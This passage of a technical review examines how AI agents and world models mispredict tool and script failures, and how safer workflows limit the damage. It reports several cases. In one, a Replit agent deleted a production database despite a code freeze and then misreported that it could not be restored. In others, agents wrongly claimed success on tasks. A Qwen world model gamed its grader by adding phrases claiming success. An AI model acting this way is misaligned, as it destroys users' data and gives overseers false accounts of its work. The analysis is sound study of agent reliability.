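The paper doesn't report how many failed runs MLE-World predicted would succeed, so it's unclear whether the model leans toward success. It predicted failure for 23 of the 525 clean runs, a false-error rate of 4.4%. It mislabeled 209 of the 1,175 runs that crashed or timed out, but some of those labels named the wrong exception rather than success, so its false-success rate could be anywhere up to 17.8%. At this test's failure rate of 69%, the signal-detection formula gives a balanced result if about 20 of the 209 were predictions of success. If many more were, the model leaned toward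 success.

MLE-World's advantage over prompted models shrank on unfamiliar tasks. On 300 scripts from three tasks absent from its training, it correctly predicted the exception type, or that there would be no exception, 60.3% of the time, against 63.7% for DeepSeek. It still predicted the printed output better, at 53.3% against 42.1%. Much of its skill therefore seems to come from learning the particular tasks and their data, which a general model has no chance to do.

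### Training that hides or discourages failure

The previous section left open whether a shortage of failures in training text makes a model predict success. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the data, so its training included no failed calls. They trained another copy on 6,230 calls, including 1,000 failures and 1,000 successful calls that changed nothing.

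On the 100 test calls that left the data unchanged, the first copy got none of the replies right, while the second got 78% right. The first copy wrote that the update had succeeded, even where the tool returned an error. Yet it correctly left the data unchanged in 96% of these calls, which is another sign that an unchanged state doesn't prove a model has predicted failure.

The experiment shows that a model trained without failures can produce false successes, but it is an extreme case because ordinary training text contains some errors. The first copy also announced updates after successful calls that only looked something up, so it may have learned one style of reply rather than an expectation that calls succeed.

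Developers of world models sometimes remove failures from training data for practical reasons. The Qwen team skipped turns in which an agent produced garbage, received an error and tried again. In the graphical environments, it also removed actions that had no visible effect, usually because the system was slow. Keeping these actions would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did, according to *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The concern is sensible, but a click that does nothing is also a failure an agent needs to anticipate. The team didn't measure how the filters affected predictions of failure.

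Ko and colleagues kept failed runs, and 59% of their training scripts crashed or timed out. But they removed runs that failed because of competition for the GPU, memory limits on the host machine or network faults. Their results therefore cover failures caused by the script, its data and its packages, but not some of the failures that are hardest to foresee from a prompt.

Reinforcement learning can also directly reward predictions of success. When the Qwen team used a language model to grade predictions, the world model learned to raise its grade by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team then based a tenth of the reward on fixed rules and instructed the grader to require exact matches for output with only one correct form. The team doesn't report how often the phrases appeared in predictions for failed actions, but this is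 one of the few documented cases of training that encouraged a model to predict success regardless of what happened.

### Whether hidden preconditions explain the mistakes

A hidden precondition can lead even an unbiased model to predict success for actions that fail, because they look the same as actions that succeed. If 100 attempts to pick up an object look identical in the prompt, but 20 fail because the agent's hands are full, the most accurate forecast is success every time. The model would be biased only if it gave too high a probability of success, such as 99% instead of 80%.

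If the prompt stated what the agent is holding, a good forecaster would get all 100 right. Any remaining false successes would have to come from something else, such as careless reading or an expectation of success.

Hidden preconditions may explain several of these results. The failed pickup probably depended on something the model hadn't taken into account. When Liu and colleagues supplied the full data and code, six of the seven models predicted at least 80% of the failures. MLE-World identified every syntax error, which is visible in the script, but only half of the 26 `IndexError` cases, which often depend on the size of the data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that simulations are less accurate when the prompt lacks a detailed starting state.

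Missing information about the environment doesn't explain every wrong prediction. Claude predicted that a call would schedule a workout, although it had the code and data that made the call fail. The models that invented rejections also had all the information they needed. The clearest evidence comes from the prompted models tested by Ko and colleagues. DeepSeek correctly labelled 66.5% of the scripts with syntax errors and 72.1% of those with missing files. Qwen3-Coder-Next correctly labelled 29.2% and 41.9%, respectively. Only 43 scripts had missing files, so the differences are uncertain. But recognizing a syntax error requires no knowledge of the environment, so a fuller description of the machine wouldn't fix the models' mistakes on those scripts.

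Hidden preconditions are therefore a plausible cause of many false successes in real environments, but they can't be the only one. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. A direct test would be to give one model the same failing calls twice, once with the fact that determines the outcome included in the prompt and once without it, along with matching calls that succeed. The *EnvSimBench* data would suit this test well because a researcher could delete a single field, such as a task's status, and leave everything else the same.

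## Failures partway through a task and the states they leave

A failed command can create hidden conditions that make later commands fail. If a script stops after three of its eight changes, it leaves the machine in a state that the agent didn't plan for and hasn't observed, so the agent bases every later prediction on the wrong state. An agent therefore has to predict both whether a task will fail and how far it will get first.

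### How many ways a task can end

Suppose a task has n steps in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, and a failed step has no effect. The task can end with any number of steps done, from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 possible end states. The forecast "it will work" describes the state in which all n steps are done, and "it will fail and change nothing" describes the state in which none are. Neither describes the other n − 1 states, which are partial completions.

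For example, an online shop wants to rename a column in its database from `price` to `unit_price`, and a new version of its software uses the new name. An agent plans five steps:

1. Put up a maintenance page, which closes the shop to customers.
2. Copy the new version to the server.
3. Rename the column.
4. Switch from the old version to the new one.
5. Take down the maintenance page.

| Step that fails | State of the shop |
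|---|---|
| 1 | Open and unchanged |
| 2 | Closed, with the old software and the old database |
| 3 | Closed, with the new version on the server but not running, and the old database |
| 4 | Closed, with the new database but the old software, which looks for `price` |
| 5 | Closed, although the new software and the new database both work |
| None | Open, with the new software and the new database |

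The right repair depends on the state. If step 3 fails, the agent can reopen the shop by taking down the maintenance page. If it does the same after step 4 fails, customers will reach software that can't find any prices. An agent that took every failure to mean "nothing changed" would leave the shop closed in four of the five cases. Real tasks can have more end states, because a single step can also fail halfway, for instance after copying half the files.

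If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that exactly k steps are done when the task ends is

P(k) = pᵏ(1 − p) for k < n, and P(n) = pⁿ

A task with 20 steps that each succeed 98% of the time finishes about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). It fails at the first step 2% of the time and at a later step about 31% of the time, so about 94% of failures leave something changed. Success is still the most likely single outcome, so a forecaster who always names the most likely outcome will never predict a partial completion.

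A small overestimate of each step's chance of success becomes a large one over a long task. If a task has 20 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, it will finish about 67% of the time, but a model that puts each step's chance at 99.5% will expect it to finish about 90% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, however. Steps that rely on the same password or disk tend to succeed or fail together, so more than 67% of the tasks would finish.

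### Failures that look like successes

These sums assume that the task stops when a step fails, but many scripts carry on. By default, a Unix shell that meets an error runs the next line anyway:

```bash
cp -r site backup
rm -r site
```

If the disk fills up during the first command, the shell copies only part of the site and then deletes the original. The script still returns 0 because its exit code is that of its last command. A commenter on Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes a version of this mistake that has caught many human developers, in which a script tries to enter a folder that doesn't exist, stays in the root folder and deletes everything there.

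A task that continues after errors can also end in many more states than one that stops at the first error. If any combination of steps can succeed or fail, five steps can have up to 2⁵ = 32 end states instead of six, and 20 steps can have more than a million.

Pipelines, which pass the output of one command to the next, hide failures in a similar way. The following line copies a database called `shop` and compresses the copy:

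```bash
pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.gz
```

In the Bash shell, a pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command. If `pg_dump` is piped into `gzip` and can't connect to the database, `gzip` compresses empty input and returns 0. The result is a valid archive with no data. An agent that checked only the exit code and whether the file existed would wrongly conclude that the backup had succeeded.

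A program can also catch an error and return an ordinary value in its place:

```python
def stock_level(item):
    try:
        return database.lookup(item)
    except ConnectionError:
        return 0
```

A program or agent that receives 0 from `stock_level` can't tell whether the warehouse is empty or the connection failed, because the function doesn't report an error. If a program orders new stock whenever the level reaches 0, a brief network fault could trigger an order for every item in the shop. Language models may be prone to writing such code if their training penalises crashes, because a function that returns a default value can pass a test that it would fail by crashing, though this explanation is a conjecture.

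### Retries, timeouts and clean-up

The natural response to a failure is to retry the task, which is safe only if repeating the finished steps does no harm. Engineers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent, but raising it by $10 is not. Suppose a program transfers $100 by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another, but fails between the two steps. If the program retries from the start and succeeds, the first account loses $200 in total and the second gains $100.

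Retries can also hide the original fault. If step 4 of the shop's deployment fails and the agent reruns the whole plan, the second attempt stops at step 3 because the database no longer has a `price` column. The new error is about the missing column, which draws attention away from the real problem in step 4.

After a timeout, the agent may not know which steps need repeating. If the request never reached the server, the agent needs to retry it. If the server is still working on the request, a retry may collide with the first attempt. If the server finished but its reply was lost, a retry repeats the action.

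After a step fails, an agent sometimes tries a more forceful command, which can turn a harmless failure into a damaging one. In *Agent wiped D*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes asking an agent to delete the files it had downloaded during a session. The deletion failed because one of the programs was still running and Windows had locked its files. The agent then tried a command that deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. Because of a mistake in the quotation marks, the command applied to the whole D: drive and removed about 80 GB of data. Folders that other programs were using survived, so this deletion was also incomplete. The account is one user's report, but the sequence is plausible.

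Clean-up is also dangerous when the agent or its tools have a wrong record of the current state. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer named Grigorev used an agent to clean up duplicate systems. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation with wrong information about which systems were real, and it erased the production system. As far as the published account shows, the deletion command worked as designed but on the wrong target. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

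### The Gemini CLI incident

The best-known example of an agent building on a step that had apparently failed comes from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, on a Windows computer. Gupta, who is not a developer, published a transcript and an analysis. According to that account and the extracts quoted in later coverage, the events ran as follows:

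1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent found that it couldn't rename its own working folder. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to create the new folder one level up, which is what `..` means.
3. It treated the folder as created and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files.
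4. Subfolders remained in the original location, so the agent tried to move them individually.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on the desktop and couldn't find it. The agent searched too, without success. Its output then stated that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the data was lost.

Gupta blamed the way Windows handles a missing destination. If `archive` is a folder, `move notes.txt ..\archive` puts the file inside it. If nothing called `archive` exists, the same command moves the file up one level and renames it `archive`. On this theory, `mkdir` had failed, so each `move` renamed a file "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last file. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, reported this explanation as fact. Google did not respond to questions from Mashable.

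The reconstruction is probably wrong about the overwriting. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name that doesn't exist, and that `move` normally asks before overwriting. Another believed that Windows would have created the missing folder, which would also rule out overwriting. Two commenters noted that overwriting should have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and one of them found no such file in the output. Gupta acknowledged in the original post having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and said that AI had helped with the analysis.

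The thread's last comment quotes a later message in which Gupta reports finding the files in the root folder of the C: drive and apologises for raising the alarm. If the quotation is accurate, the agent misplaced the files but did not destroy them. The evidence is second-hand, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still describes a permanent deletion, though it attributes the claim to Gupta.

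Ars Technica described the fault as confabulation, meaning that the model invented a successful operation and built on it. That description combines two different mistakes, and which one the agent made depends on what `mkdir` did:

- If `mkdir` failed and returned an error message, the agent misread the result.
- If `mkdir` failed and the agent received no sign of it, there was nothing to misread. The agent relied on the usual outcome of the command without checking it, which is a mistaken prediction.
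- If `mkdir` created the folder somewhere unexpected, the agent was right that the command would succeed but wrong about the state it would produce. One commenter suggested that `..` might have pointed to a different place than the agent assumed, which would fit with the files turning up on another part of the drive.

The agent had also sent files to a place it couldn't inspect. According to its output, security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder.

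Its last assessment was apparently too pessimistic, since it declared the files lost when they were probably still on the disk. The same month, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on 1,206 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then made a similar mistake by telling him that the data could not be restored, when in fact the restore feature worked. After a failure partway through a task, an agent can overestimate the damage as well as miss it.

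### Agents that believe they have succeeded

Incident reports can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody reports the runs in which an unchecked step worked. Experiments can measure this, and *From Language to Action* gives some of the clearest numbers on believed and actual success. Its simulated robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on shelves and, in a second task, swap the mug and the cube. The robot could hold only one object at a time, so to swap two it had to put one down in a temporary place. If it stopped there, the swap would be only partially complete.

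| Model | Swap attempts | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 100% |

DeepSeek reported success every time, so it was wrong in about 75 of its 306 attempts. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder were less consistently overconfident. The simulator reported failures of single actions. For example, when the robot tried to put an object in an occupied place, the tool returned a message that explained the problem. Models usually changed their plan after such a message, but they sometimes wrongly treated the new plan as successful. In some failures, the model refused to start because it treated the task as already finished.

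These were beliefs about finished runs rather than forecasts. The experiment also used models from 2025. To run DeepSeek on their own computers, the researchers had compressed it to about two bits per parameter, which may have made it less accurate.

In the experiment, each model saved a report of every run in a searchable memory and labelled it a success or failure by its own judgment. A model that wrongly believed a swap had succeeded could therefore save the failed attempt as an example to follow in later tasks. Qwen3 Coder's success on the swap fell slightly as its memory grew, and the researchers suspect wrongly labelled runs were the reason. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly and the overall effect of memory was inconclusive.

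Agents don't always neglect preconditions. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 records of three models working with files and databases. One task required creating two files in a folder that, unmentioned in the instructions, didn't exist. Granite 4 Small, the weakest of the three, created the folder first and completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. The one failure came from a missing bracket in its request to the tool. The model may simply have reproduced a common sequence, but the result counts against the idea that models ignore preconditions in general.

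The same model did worse when the precondition was a fact about one particular system. In the database tasks, it regularly began by querying tables whose names it had guessed, such as `orders` when the real name was `enterprise_orders`. The database returned an error, and in successful runs the model then looked up the correct names. It completed 13 of 30 runs of the simplest database task, and all 30 runs of a version with instructions to look up the database's structure first.

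Unlike a wrong table name, a wrong value in a search often produces no error. In some runs, Granite filtered the records by region using "SW", which it had guessed without checking how the database recorded regions. The query was valid but matched nothing, so the database returned 0, and Granite gave that as its answer without verifying it. As with `stock_level`, the failure was hard to notice because the result was an ordinary number.

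Agents can fail to recover from visible errors as well as hidden ones. In a task that involved reading lines from a text file, Roig found six runs in which Granite never recovered from a badly formatted request, although the tool returned a message describing the problem, and only two in which it did recover. A clear error message can help an agent correct its picture of the state, but a weak model may not be able to use it.

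### Mistakes that appear several steps later

In each of these cases, something failed at an identifiable step. A plan can also go wrong even though every step runs. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, tested this with 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen that has 77 possible actions and 262 objects. They distinguish two kinds of failure:

- An immediate failure breaks a precondition and blocks the action, such as picking up an egg while already holding a bowl.
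- A latent failure blocks nothing when it happens but spoils the result. In the main example, a robot cuts raw chicken on a board and later cuts salad vegetables on the same board without washing it. Both actions work, but the salad is contaminated.

The simulator carries out a plan step by step, checking each step's preconditions and tracking hidden properties such as contamination. After the last step, it inspects the kitchen for unresolved problems. Six models wrote complete plans in advance, which needed about 27 actions on average. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure. Many of these failures were irreversible. For example, washing a contaminated board afterwards doesn't make the salad safe.

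Some latent failures resemble the last partial state of the shop's deployment, where the new software works but the maintenance page is still up. The models often left the oven on or the refrigerator open after the dish was ready. Lu and colleagues attribute this to planning that focuses on the goal and neglects what remains to be done afterward.

They also tested whether feedback helps, and the table shows the results for GPT-5.4. In two methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, the model receives an update from the simulator after every action. In the last three rows, the model gets no feedback but is prompted to work out how each action changes the state, to check each action for hazards, or to do both and revise the action if necessary.

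| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Feedback after each action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Feedback after each action (Inner Monologue) | 0.28 | 1.91 |
| Predict state changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Predict, check and revise | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Feedback almost eliminated immediate failures but increased latent failures by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions a model takes while replanning create more opportunities for hidden problems. The simulator reports when it blocks an action, but it gives no warning when an action succeeds and contaminates something. An agent can read every result correctly and still be wrong about the state, because the results don't contain the information it needs.

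Tracking the state alone did not reduce latent failures either. The model also had to look for hazards, perhaps because a record that the board has touched raw chicken helps only if the model checks whether that matters. With both instructions, 54% of GPT-5.4's plans were error-free, compared with 13% without them.

It is unclear how much of this is happy-path bias. A model may omit a precaution because it predicts that nothing will go wrong, or because it failed to identify the hazard. The scoring can't distinguish the two, since it penalises missed hazards but not needless precautions, and a plan that washed the board after every action would score well.

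### What tests of prediction leave out

Much less evidence exists on whether models can forecast a partial completion. Consider a program that charges a list of customers:

```python
for order in orders:
    charge(order.card, order.total)
```

If a program charges orders one at a time and the third order has no card, it might stop with an `AttributeError` after charging two people. Two models could both predict this exception, but one might correctly predict that two customers have been charged while the other predicts that nobody has. Tests such as *THROWBENCH* and the one by Spiess and colleagues would give both models full marks, because they score only the exception and not what the program did before it. But the second model would probably recommend running the program again, which would charge the first two customers twice.

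The same problem affects forecasts of whole tasks. Suppose each of the five steps in the shop's deployment succeeds 98% of the time, so the whole deployment has a 90% chance of success. Two forecasters both predict 90%. The first assigns the remaining 10% to "fails and changes nothing", while the second spreads it almost evenly over the five possible stopping points. A test that scores only predictions of whether the deployment will succeed rates them equally, even though the first forecaster assigns zero probability to partial completion, which happens in about 7.6% of runs.

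*EnvSimBench*, the test by Liu and colleagues, scores the state after a tool call, but every failed call in it leaves the data unchanged. A model that always assumed failures have no effect would get the state right on all of them. *MLE-World* comes closer to measuring partial completion, because models must predict what a script will print and whether it will write its results file. The printed output and the results file can show how far a script got before it crashed, but they don't cover other files or data it may have altered.

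Lu and colleagues examine the resulting state most directly, since their simulator checks the kitchen after the last step. However, they score the plans that models write, not the models' predictions of the state those plans will leave. Two models that write the same plan get the same score, even if one would have predicted the contaminated salad when asked and the other would have predicted a safe one.

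## Making failure predictions better and limiting the cost of missed failures

An agent can reduce the harm from missed failures by predicting failures better or by arranging its work so that a missed failure does little damage. Some ways to improve prediction don't require retraining, such as mentioning exceptions in the prompt, or taking a vote among several answers and abstaining when they disagree. Retraining can also help. Training on terminal data raised Qwen-AgentWorld's overall score, although that score didn't separate failures from successes.

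### Training on records of execution

Meta trained its Code World Model (CWM) partly on execution traces, which record what a program does line by line. A trace alternates between observations and actions. The action is the next line of code, and the observation gives the local variables just before that line runs. Suppose a program calls this function with an empty list:

```python
def average(prices):
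    total = sum(prices)
    return total / len(prices)
```

In simplified form, the trace looks like this:

| Event | What the trace records | Line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `prices` is `[]` | `def average(prices):` |
| Next line | `prices` is unchanged | `total = sum(prices)` |
| Next line | `prices` is unchanged, `total` is `0` | `return total / len(prices)` |
| Exception | `ZeroDivisionError` | `return total / len(prices)` |

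An exception has the same format as a normal return, with the line and a value but no variables. To predict the crash, the model has to choose "exception" instead of "return" as the next event. The empty list is already in its context when it makes that choice, and nobody has to ask whether the program might fail.

The training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To measure their effect, the researchers trained several smaller models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the models' success rate at repairing real software barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. That rate rose to 22.1% when the researchers added records of agents working on code in a terminal. They kept the records of agents that failed to fix the bug, and trained the model to predict the terminal's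 responses as well as the agent's actions.

The CRUXEval gain shows that traces help a model calculate results, but every original CRUXEval question has an ordinary value as its answer. *CWM* gives no separate accuracy for exceptions. The traces also leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as files it has written, so a model can't learn from them what a crashed script leaves behind.

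Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained CWM further so that it could skip parts of a run, as a programmer does with a debugger. One command has the model jump to the end of the program and predict whether it exits normally, exits with an error or never exits. An agent needs almost exactly this forecast, but the main results don't report accuracy separately for each outcome. The model reliably predicted the type of the next event, and exceptions are one of those types. But if exceptions are rare, a model could score well on this measure and still miss most of them.

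A model that follows a program line by line can run out of tokens before the program ends. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that this happened to some of CWM's traces, which had a limit of about 8,000 tokens. One cause was code that changes a list while looping over it and so never finishes. A model that only follows such a loop never predicts that it is endless.

A mistake early in a trace also makes the later steps wrong. In a test where programs repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables, CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because the model generated the wrong next line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. A model like this could correctly work out what each line of a long script does and still miss an exception near the end, because an earlier mistake had put the wrong lines in its trace.

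### Training on bugs, and whether false errors rose

Bayer and colleagues tried to correct the bias toward "no violation" that they had found in 14 models. They used a symbolic execution tool, which follows a program's paths without fixing the inputs and works out which inputs lead to an error. From its output, they selected 3,208 traces of C programs with a bug that occurs on every input, and trained Qwen3-8B on them for about ten minutes.

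| Qwen3-8B | Violations detected | Correct programs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct answers | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| After training, direct answers | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Before training, with reasoning | 48.0% | 85.4% |
| After training, with reasoning | 67.3% | 78.0% |

For direct answers, false errors rose. If they account for almost all of the lost accuracy on correct programs, the criterion fell from about 0.67 to 0.34, but sensitivity (d′) also fell, from about 1.3 to 1.0. The model reported bugs more readily without getting better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

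The table understates how well the trained model does with reasoning, because the model ran out of tokens on 13.4% of the programs and the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong. Among the programs it answered, it detected 77.1% of violations and recognised 90.8% of correct programs, compared with 50.8% and 91.2% for the untrained model answering directly. On those figures, sensitivity rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 and the rate of false errors hardly changed. However, the unanswered programs may have been harder, in which case these figures overstate the trained model's improvement.

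Detection depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Training on the same C files without the traces lowered detection to 40.2%, and training on all 34,495 traces, including those with no bug, lowered it to 39.9%. Putting two example traces in the prompt instead of training on them also lowered detection. Extra information in a prompt isn't always enough, as Marinov and colleagues also found when they supplied a language's formal rules.

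### Following the path to the exit

A control-flow graph maps the paths a program can take. Each node is a statement or a condition, and each edge leads to a node that can run next. An `if` has two outgoing edges, and a loop has an edge back to its start. CodeFlow, built by Le and colleagues, predicts which nodes will run on a given input. If the predicted path stops before the exit, CodeFlow predicts a crash at the furthest node the path reached. In `average`, the path for an empty list would reach the `return` line but not the exit.

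CodeFlow predicted exactly which lines would run for 75.24% of programs, compared with 68.13% for GPT-4o. The paper also reports 97.51% accuracy at detecting runtime errors, but its figures for other models on that task are inconsistent, so the size of CodeFlow's advantage is unclear.

In *Cerberus*, Dhulipala, Rong and Nguyen (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. They first tried simply asking GPT-4o to list the exceptions that a Java program could raise. Only 32% of the exceptions it listed were right, and it found 31% of the real ones. It wrongly predicted a `NumberFormatException` in at least 42 of 100 programs.

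Cerberus uses two models. One writes an input for the program, and the other predicts which lines will run on that input and whether they will raise an exception. The first model then writes another input to reach lines that earlier inputs missed. Once the inputs cover every line, or stop reaching new ones, the first model focuses on causing exceptions. This raised precision to 72% and recall to 56% on complete Java programs.

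Which part of the design helped is less clear. With two models but no feedback between them, precision was 49% and recall 36%. Feedback raised these to 52% and 38%. The table gives 72% and 56% for the full system, but the percentage gains in the text correspond to 58% and 41%, which are the full system's scores on incomplete code. Whichever figures are right, dividing the work between models accounts for a large part of the improvement.

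Cerberus also flagged errors in 8 of 50 snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow that were labeled sound, a false-error rate of 16%. But the label meant only that developers who reused a snippet had added no error handling. When Dhulipala and colleagues examined another 100 snippets with the same label, they confirmed by running the code that 79 could raise an unhandled exception. Some of the eight flagged snippets may therefore have contained real errors.

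None of this shows what happens when an agent lists the ways its next command could fail before running it. Lu and colleagues tested something closer, hazard checks in a simulated kitchen, but their scoring did not count needless precautions.

### When a prediction should trigger a check

Suppose a run fails with probability p and a failure costs L. A check costs k and avoids a share r of the loss. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the agent pays k and still expects to lose pL(1 − r). The check is worthwhile if

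p × L × r > k

Suppose a failed database change would take 8 hours to repair, and a two-minute check would avoid 90% of that repair time. If the true probability of failure is 3%, the check saves 0.03 × 480 × 0.9, or about 13 minutes on average, so the agent should make it. A model that estimates the probability at 0.2% calculates a saving of under 1 minute and skips the check. Over 100 such changes, skipping the check would lead to about 24 hours of repairs, compared with under 6 hours for the checks and remaining repairs combined if the agent checked every time.

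The break-even probability is k/(Lr), here about 0.46%. Estimating 1% when the true probability is 10% is a large error, but it still leads to the right decision because both are above the threshold. Estimates do harm when they fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and for failures that cause large losses, the threshold is so low that even mild optimism can push an estimate below it.

Past runs are a safer source for the failure probability p than a model's impression, but a short record of success proves little. If 3% of runs fail, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 runs in a row will all succeed. It takes about 650 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 0.46% with 95% confidence. Few teams have that many records of one kind of change, so when a failure would be serious, it makes more sense to require the check for every action of that kind.

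Checks can also raise false alarms. If the check wrongly stops 2% of sound runs and each stop wastes half an hour, the break-even probability rises from 0.46% to about 0.6%. The check is still well worth making at 3%.

Ko and colleagues built a version of this rule into MLE-World, their model that predicts the results of machine-learning scripts. An agent uses the prediction when the model's confidence is high enough and runs the script otherwise. The confidence threshold depends on the predicted outcome. Scripts that crash usually do so within seconds, so the agent can run many of those predicted to fail without losing much time. A successful script may train for hours, so the agent accepts predictions of success at lower confidence. It always runs a script with a new best predicted score, since it needs a verified result to submit. This approach reduced the time spent on real runs and broadly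 maintained performance. However, the agent never runs a script predicted to time out, so it can't find out whether that prediction was wrong.

An accurate prediction is also of little use if the response doesn't address the cause. Some coding systems predict during a run that an agent will fail, then restart it or hand the task to another model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that these predictors mostly detect hard tasks and weak models, not runs that have gone wrong. If the task is beyond the model, restarting avoids almost none of the loss, so r is close to zero however accurate p is. Switching models didn't do well either, as choosing a model for each task from past runs brought no measurable gain on new tasks.

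### Moving files without relying on the forecast

Suppose an agent has to move 1,200 invoices from a folder called `inbox` to a new folder, `2026`, on an external disk, and then email the accountant. The obvious method is to create the folder and run `mv inbox/* /mnt/archive/2026/`. Between two disks, `mv` copies each file and then deletes the original, so an interruption leaves the invoices in two places. The following script is safer:

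```bash
set -e
mountpoint /mnt/archive
test ! -e /mnt/archive/2026
mkdir -p /mnt/archive/2026.partial
rsync -a --checksum --delete inbox/ /mnt/archive/2026.partial/
diff -r inbox /mnt/archive/2026.partial
mv -T /mnt/archive/2026.partial /mnt/archive/2026
```

The first line makes the script stop at the first command that fails. The next two check the preconditions that the disk is connected and that nothing called `2026` exists on it yet. `test -d /mnt/archive` wouldn't be enough to show that the disk is connected, because it only checks whether a folder exists, and that folder can remain on the computer's own disk when the external one is unplugged. A precondition can also change after the test, for instance if another program fills the disk. The agent should also confirm that it can read the destination, which wasn't possible in the Gemini CLI incident.

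A trial run would catch other mistakes, such as a wrong folder or an unexpected number of invoices. Adding `--dry-run --verbose` to the `rsync` line lists the files it would copy without copying them. But a dry run writes nothing, so it can't show that the disk will fill up. Copying ten real invoices would test writing, but not whether the disk has room for the other 1,190.

The script's main protection is working on a copy. It fills `2026.partial`, compares every file with the original, and only then renames the folder `2026`. Renaming a folder within one disk is normally a single step, so other programs find either no `2026` folder or a complete one.

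| What goes wrong | After `mv` | After the script |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails after 700 files | 700 invoices on the disk, 500 in `inbox` | All 1,200 in `inbox`, plus 700 copies |
| One invoice can't be read | 1,199 on the disk, one in `inbox` | All 1,200 in `inbox`, plus 1,199 copies |
| A copy is damaged on the way | A damaged invoice and no original | The original, and an error from `diff` |

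In all three cases, the agent can fix the fault and run the script again. `mkdir -p` accepts a folder that already exists, and `rsync` copies only what is missing or different, so repeating these steps does no harm. If the failure was a timeout, the agent should first check that the earlier copy has stopped.

Working on a copy also makes the forecast less important. If a failed run wastes 10 minutes instead of 8 hours, a two-minute check that avoids 90% of the loss saves time on average only when the probability of failure is above 22%. Skipping the check is then the right decision whether the model estimates that probability at 0.2% or at the true 3%.

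The method uses extra disk space, and its one dangerous step is deleting the originals. If an invoice arrives after the comparison, it exists only in `inbox`, so the agent should delete only the files it compared or keep the whole folder for a few weeks.

### Transactions and actions that can't be undone

The final rename is a small transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Databases offer transactions for their own records, but an agent's task may involve files, a database and several outside services. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to a whole task. The task commits, making its changes final, only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses the changes or compensates for them. The protection depends on what the conditions check. Catching a half-finished copy, for example, requires checking that the folder holds the same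 1,200 files, not just that it exists.

The email to the accountant needs different treatment because no later action can unsend it. *Atomix* (2026) describes a travel booking with the same problem. The agent can get a refund on a flight hold and can cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't take back a confirmation email. Other irreversible actions include publishing a document that people then read, revealing a password, and permanently deleting the only copy of a file. Changing a revealed password limits the damage but doesn't make the old one secret again.

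The safest course is to delay such actions until everything else has worked. *Cordon* (2026) does this for agents by recording reversible local changes as they happen while holding back effects on the outside world, such as emails. It releases the approved effects only if the task passes validation. This works only if tools with outside effects are correctly labelled. If a tool labelled as a file operation also notifies customers, the notification would go out before validation.

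Some tasks can't postpone an outside action, because a later step needs its result. If such a task fails, the agent needs compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare for this. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while planning the task, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate agent uses it to undo them.

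A compensating action can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action needs its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence of the original. If undoing each of ten steps works 98% of the time and failures are independent, undoing all ten works only about 82% of the time. A model that overestimates its plan's chance of success may overestimate the accompanying recovery plan's chance just as much, so the recovery plan needs testing too.

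After using any of these methods, the agent still has to check the resulting state. For the invoices, it should list `2026` and compare its contents with the originals. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* explains that an error from a web service doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the mail service returns an error or doesn't answer, the agent should therefore look for the email in the sent folder before trying again, and allow for a delay before it appears there.

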